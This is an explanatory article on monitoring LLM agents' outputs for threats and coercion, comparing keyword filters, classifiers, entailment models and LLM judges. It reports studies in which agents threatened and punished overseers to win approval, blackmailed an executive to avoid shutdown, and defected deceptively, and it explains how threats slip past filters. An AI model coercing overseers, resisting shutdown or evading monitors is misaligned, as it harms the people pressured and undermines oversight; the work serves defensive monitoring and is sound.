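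The models and detectors in this experiment are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The retraining result still suggests a difference between learned classifiers and keyword filters. After training on a few thousand examples, a classifier could apply what it had learned to new replies. Someone compiling a keyword list from the same examples could extract only words and phrases, most of which would also occur in harmless text.

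### Listed words in harmless messages

Whole-word matching prevents false alarms such as "harm" in "harmless", but it does nothing when the complete word occurs in a harmless sense.

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) measured how common such harmless uses were on Twitter. They took a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing entries from Hatebase, a lexicon of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three people labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The researchers told them to consider the context, because even a very offensive word did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech.

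Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, 5% were hate speech, about three quarters were offensive but not hateful, and about one in six were neither. On these tweets, Hatebase therefore had a precision of 5% as a filter for hate speech, but would have had a precision of more than 80% as a filter for offensive language in general. An operator has to decide which harm a list is for before measuring its precision.

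Many of the harmless tweets were in the sample only because Hatebase listed words such as "charlie" and "bird". Some of the offensive tweets quoted rap lyrics, and others used slurs casually between acquaintances. The sample cannot be used to measure what Hatebase missed, because every tweet in it was selected for containing a Hatebase entry. The tweets also come from Twitter in the 2010s. An LLM customer service agent would rarely use a slur casually, so the same lexicon might well be more precise on its messages.

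Davidson and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labelled tweets. Its precision for hate speech was 44%, compared with the lexicon's 5%, but it missed 39% of the hateful tweets, all of which the lexicon had flagged. It also made some of the same mistakes as a word list, such as misclassifying a tweet in which a gay man was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a leading role.

#### Technical vocabulary and long texts

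Many professions have ordinary terms that sound violent or obscene elsewhere. Programmers kill processes, and doctors discuss sexual health. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined how a word list affected C4, a very large collection of web pages on many subjects, used for training language models. C4's creators had removed every page that contained any entry from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions.

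Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or consisted of legal and political documents. The list therefore removed a great deal besides sexual material, its most obvious target. The grouping was automatic and went by topic, so it does not show that the other 69% of pages were harmless.

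The list reduced C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, or by about 8%, but it removed about 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. Length matters because one match is enough to remove a page, and a long text has more chances to contain one. If every word has a probability *p* of being a harmless match, and the words are independent of each other, then the chance of a false alarm in a text of *n* words is:

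false alarm chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a filter flags an average of one harmless word in every 10,000, a 50-word email has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and a 5,000-word report has a chance of about 39%. These figures assume that matches are independent. In practice they cluster, since a medical report may use the same listed term twenty times, but longer texts are still more likely to trigger a false alarm. An operator who tests a lexicon on short chat replies and then applies it to an agent's reports can expect many more false alarms per text than in the test.

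#### Identity terms and dialects

Words such as "gay" appear both in abuse and in ordinary conversation about the people they describe. Dodge and colleagues looked for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion in C4, and found that pages mentioning a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They read a random sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, so the list was often right, but its mistakes heavily affected gay and lesbian people.

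The list also removed an estimated 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect estimates come from a statistical model trained on tweets and census data, and they describe the language of a page, not its author. They may be rough, but the gap is very large. Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to build such datasets.

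Blocking an agent's message, unlike removing a page from a training set, can leave a particular person without an answer. If the filter on an employee benefits agent lists "gay", someone who asks about cover for a same-sex partner may get an error or a generic apology, while a colleague who asks the same question about an opposite-sex spouse would get an answer.

#### Quotation and denial

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who calls a colleague an idiot uses the word, while someone who reports that a customer did so mentions it. Agents often need to mention abusive language when they summarise complaints, forward reports of harassment or explain why a comment was removed.

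*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examines replies that argue against hate speech or misinformation. In 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, the longest run of words shared by both averaged 3.44 words. A phrase in a lexicon could therefore easily match both the original statement and the reply. Exempting text in quotation marks would not solve this, because people often omit them in informal writing.

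Learned detectors also wrongly flagged some of these replies. For replies to hate speech, the false alarm rate was 20% for Perspective's toxicity score, 24.44% for a classifier based on ToxiGen and 8.89% for GPT-4, with margins of error of 5 to 10 percentage points. GPT-4 also missed 20% of the hateful statements. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.78% of the replies when it had failed to recognise that they only mentioned the harmful words, compared with 4.54% when it had recognised this. Instructions explaining the difference between using and mentioning harmful words reduced the errors, but a lexicon cannot be given such instructions.

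A keyword filter can also flag denials, because "You are not an idiot, the form really is confusing" contains the same listed word as the insult. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano cite an example in which Perspective scored "It's stupid and wrong" at 89% and the same sentence with "not" at 83%. They used a list of phrases such as "not stupid" to delete negated insults before scoring. A keyword filter could treat the same phrases as exceptions, but paraphrase would again be a problem, because the filter would need an exception for every way of denying an insult.

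#### Refusals that name the harm

When an agent refuses a dangerous request, it often names what it is refusing. "I can't help with building a weapon, because someone could be hurt" is the answer an operator would want, but a filter that lists "weapon" would block it. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) came across this effect in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* while testing ways to keep a language model safe after someone retrains it on harmful examples. They gave the model ten harmful requests, rated its answers with a keyword-based harm score from 0 to 100, and separately counted how often it refused.

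| Protection method | Refusals before retraining | Refusals after | Keyword harm score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 100% | 20% | 24 | 20 |
| Vaccine only | 100% | 30% | 26 | 26 |
| Booster only | 100% | 50% | 27 | 19 |

After retraining, the model refused far less often, yet its harm score stayed the same or improved. Akram and colleagues attribute this to the keyword matching, which could give a well-formed refusal a higher score than a harmful answer, so they relied on OpenAI's moderation score instead. With ten requests and one run per method, the study is too small to rank the methods, as they acknowledge. It is still a useful warning that a keyword count used to monitor an agent can go down because the agent has stopped refusing.

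### What one more word costs

A longer lexicon catches more harmful messages and usually flags more harmless ones too. In an invented example, an agent sends 1,000 messages, 20 of them harmful. The lexicon has two entries, "idiot" and "you don't have a choice". After seeing several threats to report someone to a manager, the operator adds "report".

| | Two entries | With "report" added |
|---|---|---|
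| Harmful messages flagged, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Harmless messages flagged, out of 980 | 2 | 98 |
| Recall | 40% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 10% |
| Precision | 80% | 11% |

The new entry flags four more harmful messages, along with 96 harmless ones about things like sales reports and bug reports. If one match is enough for a flag, adding an entry can't remove any flags, so recall and the false positive rate can only rise or stay the same. Precision rises only if the share of harmful messages among the newly flagged ones is higher than the lexicon's current precision. Here that share is 4%, far below the current 80%, so precision falls.

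The entry prevents four misses but adds 96 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a missed threat does more than 24 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true if a flag only adds a line to a log, but it is less likely if the filter blocks the message and leaves a customer without an answer. Davidson and colleagues recommended a smaller lexicon with higher precision over a larger one with higher recall, and published a shortened version of Hatebase.

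The operator could also replace "report" with the phrase "report you to". If this finds three of the four additional threats and flags only two more harmless messages, recall is 55% and precision is about 73%, a much better trade-off than with the single word. But the filter would still miss "Your name will be in the report I send to your manager."

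## Why coercion needs no hostile words

In a threat, the sender makes a demand and attaches a penalty to refusing it. An agent can state both the demand and the penalty in ordinary office language, so the operator who added "report" to the lexicon was looking for a shared word that threats need not contain.

### The parts of a threat

A conditional threat contains a demand, a penalty and a condition that links them. It also depends on power, because the recipient must believe the sender can impose the penalty. The purchasing agent's message to the small supplier has all four parts.

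| Part | In the supplier's case | Where a checker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Accept a lower price by Friday | The message |
| Cost | An overdue payment stays on hold | The message for the hold, the account for the due date |
| Condition | "If you can confirm", "Otherwise" | The message |
| Power | The agent can release or withhold the payment | The agent's tool permissions |

Demands and threatened penalties vary between businesses, so a lexicon would need entries for payments, deliveries, shifts, performance records and anything else one party can withhold from another. Only a few words, such as "if" and "unless", are needed to state the condition, but harmless messages use them constantly.

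Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shaped most later philosophical work on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his definition, in which one party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing something, A, if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A with a consequence that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
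4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

In the supplier's case, A is the act of insisting on the agreed price. Tone is not part of the definition. Even the third condition, which concerns the claim's content, is about how the claim changes Q's options. The claim only has to be credible, so a bluff can coerce as well as a threat that P could carry out.

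The last two conditions describe what Q does after receiving the message, so an output filter cannot check them. It can look only for what some philosophers call coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt, and not for coercion, which has to succeed.

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects that Nozick and his successors concentrate on the pressure that the coerced person feels. He starts from the coercer's power to enforce decisions about what someone else will do. His main examples of such power are force and violence, so the power to file a bad performance report might not count. The idea is still useful to an operator, who can list what an agent can do to each recipient. An agent with no control over payments, records or access has few ways to penalize a recipient, although it can still make threats it can't carry out.

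### Threats and offers

A threat and an offer can have the same logical form, in which P will do something if and only if Q does something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common way to tell them apart, which is to compare the outcome Q likes less with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. "Your money or your life" is a threat because a robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her health, so refusing leaves her worse off than the baseline. A travel agent's holiday package is an offer because a customer who turns it down goes without a free holiday, which is normal.

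For the supplier, the baseline depends on facts that the message does not contain.

| Facts outside the message | What the supplier could normally expect | What the message is |
|---|---|---|
| The goods were fine and the invoice is overdue | Payment now | A threat |
| The invoice is not due until June | Payment in June | An offer of early payment in return for a discount |
| The goods arrived damaged, and the contract lets the buyer withhold payment until the two sides agree a reduction | No payment until they agree | Use of a contractual right |

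The text is identical in all three rows, so any method that uses only the text must give the same answer for each, and at least one of those answers will be wrong. This applies to learned classifiers and LLM judges as well as word lists, if they receive only the message.

Even when the facts are known, the baseline can be unclear, because "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and "threat" is surely the better description. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. A buyer who always pays late raises a milder version of the problem. Its suppliers have learned not to expect payment on time, but if it proposes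 to pay on time in return for a discount, it is still bargaining with money it owes them.

Michael Gorr suggested always relying on the recipient's preferences. As the encyclopedia points out, this counts far too many proposals as coercive. Customers would prefer free electricity, so a power company's notice that it will disconnect people who don't pay would be coercive. Alan Wertheimer asked instead whether the sender proposes to make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by violating a right, and whether the recipient has any reasonable choice except to give in. His test correctly treats the power company's notice as non-coercive, but it requires a judgement about rights and alternatives in each case.

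David Zimmerman argued that some offers are coercive too. Suppose an employer on an island offers starvation wages to a destitute worker while stopping anyone from building a boat to leave. The offer improves the worker's present situation, but the employer helped create that situation. On this view, a checker might need to know what the sender did long before writing the message.

### Warnings and veiled threats

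Like a threat, a warning connects an action with a bad result, but the speaker will not cause that result. The sentence "If this release slips again, your manager will hear about it" is a friendly warning when it comes from a fellow reviewer who knows how the company works, but a threat when it comes from an agent that wants the release approved and has a tool for filing reports with the manager.

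Speech-act theory explains such differences by treating speech as a kind of action, such as promising, warning, ordering or threatening. The same sentence can perform different acts. Fraser (1998), in *Threatening Revisited*, concludes that a speaker who threatens conveys an intention to do something the addressee will dislike and an intention to intimidate the addressee. An LLM agent's instructions are probably the best available evidence of its intentions, but the filter normally does not receive them.

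Some linguists doubt that anyone can define threats by their wording. Storey (1995) argues in *The language of threats* that whether a message is a threat usually depends on the speaker's intent, the hearer's understanding and the context. Because language and context interact unpredictably, she considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to define a threat without considering context.

Veiled threats are even harder to catch with keywords because they leave out parts of the threat. *In the wake of hate*, a study by Nick (2018) of 30 anonymous threats from the 2016 US presidential election, compares two ways of telling someone not to move into a neighbourhood. In the explicit version, the writer promises to arrange a cross-burning on the newcomer's lawn, while the veiled version reads "If you move here, you might wake up to a nasty surprise!" The veiled version names no act and no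 one who will carry it out, and "might" makes even the surprise uncertain. A hate-speech lexicon could include "cross-burning", but an entry for "nasty surprise" would also flag advice about hidden bank fees.

The University of York, in an account of its research on threatening voices, gives an even less explicit example: "Do you like hospital food?" The question states no demand, consequence or condition, so the recipient has to infer all three. A hospital catering survey could include the same question.

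These examples involve human speakers and writers. LLM agents may favour other kinds of threat. In the most detailed test so far, they were usually quite open about what would happen if the target refused.

### Agents with instructions to coerce

Smith and colleagues believe theirs is the first study specifically about coercion between AI agents. They studied it in four environments. In three of them, an agent asks an overseer to approve something with a real defect: a product feature with gaps in its privacy compliance, code with a security weakness, or a research report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan. The fourth is the scheduling negotiation.

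The team told the requesting agent to get its way with coercive threats, without inventing facts. The results therefore show what agents can and will do when instructed, but do not measure how often they would threaten someone unprompted.

The agents also received extra tools that suited their roles but could serve as leverage. In the research review, for example, the agent could file delay reports against the reviewer, and enough of these would trigger a formal review of the reviewer's role. It could also report the lead author, an early-career researcher whose tenure depended on the publication, to the research consortium. Nobody told the agent that it had leverage, so it had to find out by looking up the deadlines and the people involved.

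For the privacy review, Smith's team consulted six practitioners, including product managers and heads of operations. The practitioners found an early design unrealistic because the agent could cut off the reviewer's access to tools. They suggested that real pressure comes from deadlines, competing performance targets, escalation to senior managers and attacks on a compliance officer's reputation. People can apply all of these in correct business language.

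#### How the team counted threats

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read each transcript, decided whether the agent had expressed a threat, and quoted and classified each threat. Two further categories come directly from the log of tool calls. The shares below are based on 10,800 transcripts from the three oversight environments, and one transcript can appear in several rows.

| Technique | What counted | Share of coercion transcripts |
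|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative punishment | The agent used at least one punitive tool | 65% |
| Conditional threat | The agent said the overseer's own role, record or standing would suffer without approval | 54% |
| Escalation | The agent used punitive tools on at least two turns | 44% |
| Collateral threat | The agent said a named person would suffer without approval | 40% |

The judge's instructions separated threats from warnings much as linguists do. For a message to count as a threat, the agent had to state or imply that a refusal would bring harm to the overseer or someone else. Urgency did not count, nor did a real outside consequence such as a release shipping on Friday.

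To check the judge, Smith and colleagues paid 247 people to read 300 transcripts drawn from all the influence tests. The readers agreed with the judge on 82% of answers about whether the agent had expressed a threat, and accepted 83% of the individual coercion findings. Two people reading the same transcript agreed on only 77% of the answers about threats (0.39 after correcting for chance), even though they had the whole conversation and a written definition.

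#### Differences between models

The six models that played the requesting agent behaved very differently.

| Model | Transcripts with a threat | Transcripts with a punitive tool call | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 94% | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 98% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 94% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 57% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1% | 22% | 18% |
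| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 24% | 4% |

Sonnet refused to coerce in 95% of its transcripts and Opus in 26%, though Smith and colleagues regard these rates as upper bounds because the judge sometimes misclassified other statements as refusals. The Claude models' punitive tool calls all came from the code review, and nearly all recorded the review as blocking the release. The team calls this a routine step that is at most ambiguously coercive. The 65% figure for penalties imposed through tools therefore includes some routine administration.

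An operator cannot assume that a replacement model will make threats as rarely as the old one. At least under instructions like these, changing the model could take an agent from making almost no threats to making one in nearly every conversation.

#### Did the threats work?

Overseers approved 14% of the requests in the coercion runs, compared with 8% in runs where the agent simply presented its request. Smith and colleagues estimate the effect of the coercion instruction at 5.7 percentage points, much less than the 18.9 points for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. The effect was about 14 points in the code review and 9 in the research review, but the team found none in the privacy review. Part of the increase may come from repeated attempts rather than threats, because a coercing agent could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision.

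The effect rises to about 15 points if the analysis includes only runs in which the agent made a threat and followed its other instructions. But a method that avoids this selection gives 9.5 points, or perhaps 6 after a further correction.

The threats may not have caused the approvals. Opus almost never made threats, yet it won approval as often as Kimi, which nearly always did. Overseers approved 943 requests after a threat, almost always in their first reply or after the agent had also argued its case. They mentioned the threats or the threatened consequences in 71 sentences, but never as a reason for approving. Smith and colleagues suggest that the overseers may have found the arguments convincing, or that the arguments may have let them give in without appearing to. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that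 it had no bearing on the decision.

In the scheduling negotiation, the coercing agent could submit a critical review of the other agent's team lead or report the other agent for misconduct. It got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% normally, but 44.7% of runs ended without a meeting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted that slot in 13% of runs, and Gemma 4 31B in 79%. The coercing agent also had instructions not to compromise, which may explain much of this result.

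All the recipients were software, so this experiment cannot show how people would respond. A supplier who needs the March payment to cover wages may find a threat much harder to disregard than an overseer model did.

### Looking for the words

Two of the published threats illustrate the wording a lexicon would have to work with. In the research review, Gemini told the reviewer "I will file a third delay report against you", a report that would guarantee a formal review of the reviewer's position. In the privacy review, where Erik Lindström is the product lead, Grok threatened the "immediate filing of a delivery failure report against Erik Lindström with HR" after any rejection or delay.

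An ordinary profanity list would flag neither quotation, because neither contains a swear word, a slur or a violent verb. Their harshest words are "against" and "failure". Smith and colleagues did not test any keyword filter on their transcripts, so this inference rests on two examples rather than a measured miss rate.

An operator could build a lexicon from such examples. "Report against you" would catch Gemini's threat but miss Grok's, which targets someone else. "Report against" would catch both but would also flag an HR agent's message that an employee has withdrawn a report against a supervisor.

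#### Could a list catch the condition?

The condition might seem a better target, since it has a limited vocabulary. Nick describes the typical form of a threat as "If you (don't) X, I will Y", so an operator could add "if you don't" to the lexicon. The entry would also flag sentences such as these:

- "If you don't see the email, check your spam folder."
- "If you don't have an account, you can pay as a guest."
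- "If you don't take these tablets with food, you may feel sick."
- "If you don't confirm by noon, we will give your table to another guest."
- "If you don't return the router, we will charge you £60."

The advice about the email and the account involves no penalty, and the line about the tablets is a warning. The restaurant and the internet company each state a demand and a penalty they control. Their messages have the full form of a conditional threat, but both are ordinary notices if the customer agreed to those terms beforehand.

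A filter for the phrase would also miss many threats. The phrase appears in none of the threats to the supplier and the code reviewer in the earlier examples. The purchasing agent wrote "otherwise", and the threats to the reviewer included "If you reject the release" and "If I don't have your approval by noon". Grok wrote "any rejection or delay" instead of using an "if" clause. Other writers use "unless" or "or else", or put the demand and the consequence in separate sentences.

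Suppose that 20 of an agent's 10,000 messages are threats, and that "if you don't" occurs in 6 of them and in 2% of the other messages. A filter for that phrase would flag 6 threats and about 200 harmless messages, so its recall would be 30% and its precision about 3%. These numbers are invented, but precision would stay low across a wide range of assumptions because threats are much rarer than harmless uses of the phrase.

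A regular expression could require more of a threat's structure, such as "if you" plus "don't", "reject" or "refuse", followed by "I will" plus "report", "file" or "escalate". This would catch the threat that began "If you reject the release" without flagging the restaurant example, and it would probably be far more precise than the bare phrase. But it would still flag "If you don't have time to do the expenses form, I will file it for you", and it would miss both the supplier message and Grok's threat.

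### What one message leaves out

A filter that reads each message separately can miss a threat, even with an excellent lexicon, because the parts of the threat may be spread across several messages. Suppose an agent tells a reviewer on Monday that review delays now count towards the quarterly performance record. On Tuesday it mentions that it has drafted a delay report for the current release. On Wednesday it asks whether the reviewer has had time to look at the release again. Each message could come from a helpful colleague, but together they convey a penalty, the agent's power to impose it, and a demand.

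Even with all three messages, a keyword filter would have nothing to match, because the reviewer has to infer the connection between them.

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) simulates this kind of gradual behaviour. Four agents share a resource such as a fishing ground, and one of them follows a plan with a message and an action for every turn. A program revises the plan as the conversation develops. The paper focuses mainly on agents that build trust and then defect while still sounding cooperative, but direct or conditional threats are one of the six uncooperative strategies it tests. With GPT-4.1-mini as the model, cooperative groups kept the resource going for all 12 rounds, while groups with one uncooperative agent lasted 5.2 rounds on average across the six strategies. Threats did a middling amount of damage among the six. The uncooperative agents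 also took too much of the resource, so the simulations do not show how much harm the messages did on their own.

#### Knowledge of a secret

Some threats depend on something that both parties already know. The message "I would prefer to keep last Thursday between us. Have you thought any more about Friday's decision?" may be friendly discretion or blackmail. The recipient can tell which because they know what happened on Thursday, but a keyword filter has only the words of the message.

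Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case of blackmail by LLM agents. The researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers then threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, although nobody had told them to blackmail anyone. Such a threat can read like a formal notice, with a list of the people who will receive certain information and an assurance that it will stay confidential if the plan changes. It pressures the executive because disclosure would harm his marriage and career.

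Later Claude models threatened less in the tests by Smith and colleagues. Even when instructed to coerce, Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in only 17 of 2,221 runs across the four environments, and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. Newer models from other developers threatened freely, and Gemini, Grok and Kimi did so in nearly every oversight transcript. However, the two studies measure different things. A model that declines an instruction to threaten could still resort to blackmail on its own when one of its goals is at risk.

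#### Costs imposed by a tool call

An agent can also harm its target first and mention it later, or never. Smith's team gave the agents working tools partly so that their threats would be credible. An agent could file one report against the reviewer and then threaten to file another. After the first report, even "Have you had a chance to reconsider?" is somewhat threatening.

To detect such harm, an operator needs a log of the time and details of every tool call, like the one Smith's team used. A rule that holds every complaint about a person's performance until a manager approves it would stop the agent from filing the report automatically, whatever the accompanying message contained.

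### Debt collection

Debt collectors routinely warn people of the consequences of not paying, and much of this is legal. The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, which mainly covers companies that collect consumer debts for others, bars obscene or profane language, or other language whose natural effect is to abuse the hearer or reader. A separate rule in the Act bars threats to take any action that the collector cannot legally take or does not intend to take.

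A filter with a word list can detect much of what the rule on profanity prohibits. It can search every outgoing message for obscene terms, which a collection agent has almost no reason to use. It would still miss insults that contain no profanity.

Applying the rule on threats requires facts about the case, as with the sentence "If we do not receive payment by 30 June, we will file a claim in court."

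| Facts of the case | Where the facts are | Probable status of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The debt is valid, and the collector can sue and plans to | Account and legal files | A lawful notice |
| The legal deadline for suing has passed | Date of the last payment, state law | A threat of action that the collector may have no legal right to take |
| The collector never sues over such small debts | The company's record of lawsuits | A threat of action that it does not intend to take |
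| The consumer paid in full last week | Payment records | A threat to sue over a debt that no longer exists |

A filter that blocked the sentence would stop the lawful notice, which may be useful to someone who would rather pay than go to court, but allowing the sentence would also let through the other three. The legal test resembles Wertheimer's question about whether the sender is entitled to impose the consequence, but it also requires that the sender intend to impose it.

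A lexicon can help with a few specific threats. People in the United States do not ordinarily go to prison for failing to pay a consumer debt, so a collector has little honest use for "arrest" or "jail". An operator could reasonably list both words and accept that the filter will also stop the occasional reassurance, such as "You cannot go to jail for this debt." Few threats are so clearly improper. "We will garnish your wages" can be lawful once a court has ruled against the debtor, but for most private debts it is an empty or illegal threat before then. A checker would have to look up the court record to tell the difference.

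## How learned classifiers and LLM judges decide

A keyword filter gives the same result for "Approving it today is the only option open to you" and "The test results are attached", because neither contains an entry from its lexicon. A learned detector calculates its result from the whole text, so it can tell the two apart even if neither sentence was in its training data. Of the main kinds, fine-tuned classifiers need labelled examples of a harm before they can recognise it, entailment models need a one-sentence hypothesis, and LLM judges need a written policy.

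### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text. Engineers then train it further on messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. In use, its input is a message, sometimes with the earlier conversation. The model turns this text into a vector *h*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a final step turns the vector into a score:

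score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function then maps *w*·*h* + *b* to a value between 0 and 1. A service that covers several categories of harm can have a separate *w* and *b* for each.

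In this invented example, *h* has only two numbers, *w* is (4, 3) and *b* is −3.

| Message | *h* | *w*·*h* + *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You don't have a choice, approve it today." | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| "Approving it today is the only option open to you." | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| "The test results are attached." | (−0.6, 0.8) | −3.0 | 0.05 |

Training sets the weights. For each labelled message, the training program calculates a penalty, which is −log(score) if the message is harmful and −log(1 − score) if it is harmless. A harmful message with a score of 0.05 has a penalty of 3.0, while one with a score of 0.88 has a penalty of only 0.13. The program shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, repeating this over thousands of messages. It usually also adjusts the part of the model that produces *h*.

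The classifier can recognise a paraphrase because language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, *u*·*v* ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the table, the cosine is 0.96 between the first two messages and 0 between the first and third. The classifier gives similar scores to similar vectors, so if it was trained on the first message, it would probably flag the second.

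Similar vectors can also cause mistakes. "After midnight, the night bus is the only option open to you" may have a vector close to that of the message about approval, and the classifier will separate the two only if it learned to from its training examples. General-purpose vectors did not separate manipulative film dialogues from harmless ones in Wang and colleagues' dataset.

Classifiers that use the whole sentence avoid some of a word list's false alarms. OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* includes a test request from someone who would "kill for" a cup of coffee. The moderation service lets it through, but a filter with the entry "kill" would block it.

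A classifier of this type is not given the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones. If every threat in the training data involves violence, the classifier is likely to miss a threat to withhold payment. To cover such cases, an operator has to collect and label new examples and retrain the classifier.

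### Entailment models

One text entails another if someone who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. An entailment model learns this relation from pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. It takes a text and a hypothesis and returns a score for each label.

An operator can use the model as a detector by supplying the agent's message as the text and a statement such as "This message is manipulative" as the hypothesis. The operator then uses the entailment score as the harm score. Luo used an existing model, BART-large-MNLI, with hypotheses written for each category of harm. Researchers call this method zero-shot because the model needs no labelled examples of the harm.

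Adding a category therefore takes only one new sentence, but the result depends on how that sentence is worded. With "This message is manipulative", the model relies on whatever meaning of "manipulative" it learned from general text. "The sender is withholding money that it owes" describes the supplier's case better. However, the purchasing agent never mentions in its message that the invoice is overdue, so an accurate model should find that the message does not entail this hypothesis.

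### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives a written policy and the text to check. The policy can run to several pages, with definitions, exceptions and examples, and the operator can change it without retraining the judge. The judge's answer may be a label, a score or a label with reasons. The sample judge in OpenAI's guide returns a flag, a reason and a true or false value for each category on its list.

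LLM judges do not always follow the policy they are given. In that guide, OpenAI asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to check only for political content and misinformation. The model flagged a message from someone who wanted to know how to hurt people, even though neither category covers such a message and the model marked both as false.

Several judgements can be combined into one. Luo compared a single judge with three other arrangements:

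- A second judge sees the first one's score and reasons before giving its own score. The final score gives the first judge a weight of 70% and the second 30%.
- Two models argue over whether a reply is risky, for up to two rounds, and a separate judge scores the debate several times. The median is the final score.
- The same judge scores the reply 10, 20 or 40 times with some randomness, and the majority decides.

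The reasons an LLM judge gives can help a reviewer see which part of a policy it applied. They are weaker evidence than the matching entry from a keyword filter, because the entry caused the flag, while the judge's explanation is generated text that may not reflect what caused its verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning of these policy-reading models can contain invented content, including language that misstates the policy.

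A detector can also combine written criteria with a classifier's scores. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari et al., 2026) presents such a model, the VFM. It takes a conversation, a draft and any number of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" For each question, it returns probabilities for "yes", "no" and "not applicable". It processes the conversation once and keeps the questions separate, so adding a question does not change the answers to the others.

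### Choosing a threshold

An operator turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold. The invented results below are for a classifier that scores 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 180 | 70% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 900 | 90% | 9% |

The operator can switch to the threshold in a different row without retraining the classifier, or use two thresholds. For example, the program could block the 60 messages that score at least 0.9 and hold the 190 that score between 0.5 and 0.9 for a person to read. A basic keyword filter has no threshold to adjust, and even a weighted one gives a score of zero to every threat that contains no listed word.

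Providers set default thresholds for their own purposes. *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the French AI company Mistral's documentation for its moderation service, describes defaults based on an internal test set. Customers can use the raw scores instead, but Mistral warns that they may have to recalibrate their thresholds when it updates the model. OpenAI recommends measuring errors on a labelled set from the customer's own application. Its example is a creative writing site, which might accept a higher threshold for some sensitive topics.

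A good detector can perform poorly if its threshold is badly chosen. Luo's entailment model scored a manipulative reply higher than a harmless one about 92% of the time, yet nearly half of its manipulation flags were false at the threshold used in the test. A higher threshold would probably have removed many of those false flags but lowered recall somewhat.

A score between 0 and 1 is not always a usable probability. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests safety models on instructions for robots, including some that imply harm without asking for it. The scores of one model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, clustered so close to 1 that the chosen threshold was within 0.00000001 of the maximum, which leaves an operator very little room to adjust it. Some verdicts also changed from run to run, so the experiment used the majority verdict of three runs.

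### Do the standard categories include manipulation?

A moderation service scores text only in the categories it offers. OpenAI's has 13 categories, which cover sexual content, harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm and violence, with subcategories for more serious cases. None is named for manipulation or coercion. The closest is "harassment/threatening", but the purchasing agent's courteous message to the supplier does not look much like harassment.

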